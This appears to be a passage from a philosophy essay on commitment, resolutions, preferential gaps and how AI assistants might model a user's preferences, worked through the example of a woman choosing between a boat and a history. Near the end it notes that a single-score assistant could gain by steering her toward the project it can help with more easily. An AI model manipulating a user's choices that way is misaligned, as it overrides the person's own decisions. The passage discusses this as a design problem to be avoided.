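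Sun's account of how much a resolution weighs draws partly on Bratman's work on how people govern themselves. As Sun describes it, Bratman holds that a person's general policies have an authority that her passing wishes lack, because the policies establish where she stands. Sun extends this authority to resolutions about single actions, but says that a resolution lacks it if the person makes it against the balance of her reasons. Resolutions may then be strong only where a person's other reasons already support the same choice, yet they make the most difference where those reasons are evenly balanced. Ruth Chang, whose view Sun discusses, thinks that people can create reasons by willing only in such balanced cases. The woman's choice of the boat was a balanced case, though picking between equal options reveals little about where she stands.

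Some philosophers value resolve without treating resolutions as promises. In *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, Cohen and Handfield describe resolve as a rational capacity in its own right. They give two explanations of why it matters, one based on Richard Holton's work and another that is not consequentialist.

### Preferences over whole plans

Someone who thinks preferences are enough can accept that commitment matters and count it as part of the outcome. The woman would then be choosing between "a boat restored as she decided" and "a history written after she changed her mind", and she could prefer the first. If an outcome can include everything that led up to it, this reply is correct and refutes the strong claim that no reward could capture a commitment.

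Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utilities over whole sequences can express such preferences. Besides the difficulty of inferring these utilities from behaviour, they point out that many are too hard to compute with. They also consider preference too thin a concept, because it ranks one option above another without including the reason. If the boat gets 5 extra points because she chose it, the number does not show whether it should still get them if she chose by tossing a coin, or if her sister chose for her. Her reasons would help to settle this.

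The number also leaves out who may end the commitment. With a bonus of 5 points, the assistant may abandon the boat as soon as the history is 6 points better. If her resolution is more like a promise to herself, a better history gives her a reason to release herself from it, but the assistant cannot release her.

The three views recommend different actions as the details of the case change.

| What happens | If commitment is noise | If it is a useful policy | If it gives reasons |
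|---|---|---|---|
| The archive makes the history slightly better | Plan for the history | Keep to the boat, since the gain is too small to reopen the question | Keep to the boat unless she releases herself |
| A wet weekend puts her off the boat | Keep to the boat if the mood will pass | Keep to the boat, especially if she foresaw such moods | Keep to the boat |
| The friend she hoped to sail with moves away | Compare the projects again and plan for the better one | Ask her to think again | Ask her whether the decision still stands |

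### Projects with no common scale

All three views so far have assumed a scale like the assistant's points. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that such a scale always exists. They argue that some options are good in such different ways that a person cannot say which is better, even though the options are not equally good. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy and facing a severe risk of poverty, or moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They call this a preferential gap and cite experimental evidence that people have such gaps.

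We can use the archive to tell a gap from a tie. If the boat and the history were exactly equal, any improvement to the history would make it better than the boat. Suppose the woman agrees that the archive improves the history but still cannot say that the history is better than the boat. Giving each project a single number cannot represent this. If the boat and the original history have the same number, the improved history has a higher number than the boat. If the boat has a higher number than the improved history, she preferred the boat from the start.

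We can represent this by giving each project two scores, one for the pleasure of making something and one for its value to the neighbours. Suppose the boat scores (8, 3), the original history (3, 8) and the improved history (3, 9). The improved history beats the original on the second score and ties on the first, but neither version beats the boat on both. In that case the assistant's four-point lead came from the weights it chose, and it would be wrong to call her persistence a mistake.

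The standard objection is that people with gaps in their preferences can trade themselves into a loss. The woman might swap the improved history for the boat, and later swap the boat for the original history. She had no preference against either swap, but ends up with something plainly worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. This rule requires her to remember her past choices, as a committed person does. But it is much more permissive than commitment, because it lets her swap the boat for the improved history at any time.

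Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling choices like these in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. In the first, the person uses separate procedures to evaluate the options by different values, such as craft or usefulness to others. In the second, she weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can in that context, which may leave some options unranked. In the third, she chooses an action based on the ranking, even if it is incomplete. They present this as a way to describe people, not a design for machines, and they do not assume that people go through every stage each time.

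The proposal does not specify the stage at which commitment acts. If commitment is one of the values in the first stage, it can outweigh a real loss. If it acts only in the third stage, to settle choices the ranking left open, the woman should keep to the boat while the ranking leaves her choice open but drop it once the history is clearly better. The grid results are evidence against the second possibility as a complete account. The restaurants in the grid differ only in distance, so the ranking left nothing open, yet most players in the first experiment still took the longer way.

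More stages also give a modeller more freedom, which brings back the problem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise against utilities over whole sequences. They accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about a person's values, and suggest drawing on what language models have learnt about words such as "helpful". They would still use scalar rewards for some decisions. When people buy groceries or plan a journey, they are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, so a single score can work well.

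### Assistance without a single score

A year-long project is a harder case because the preferences the assistant is meant to serve can change along the way. When they change through learning, the assistant could try to serve the preferences the person would have if better informed. But people also change what they value by an act of will, as when they take up a new way of life, and their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. The woman was undecided before she chose and may prefer the boat now. The instruction to satisfy her preferences does not specify which of these attitudes the assistant should serve.

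Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards that people agree on for assistants. They argue that training from human feedback already works somewhat like this, because the people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than saying what they want for themselves. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows a person's values. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without trying to optimise her life.

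For the boat, that suggests telling her about the archive once, without claiming that the history is now better, and continuing to order varnish until she says otherwise. The advice is less clear if she has asked the assistant not to bring up other projects. Telling her would then reopen a question she wanted closed, and the standard of a good assistant does not by itself determine how large a gain would justify that.

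An assistant that scores every outcome on a single scale may also have an incentive to interfere with her choice. If it scores higher when it helps well, and histories are easier to help with than boats, it gains by persuading her to work on the history. Building on Thornley's work, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant whose preferences are complete within each context but not between contexts. It would rank varnishes while she works on the boat and sources if she turns to the history, but it would have no preference about which she does. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale. Such an assistant would also have no reason to mention the archive unless its designers gave it a separate rule about passing on news.
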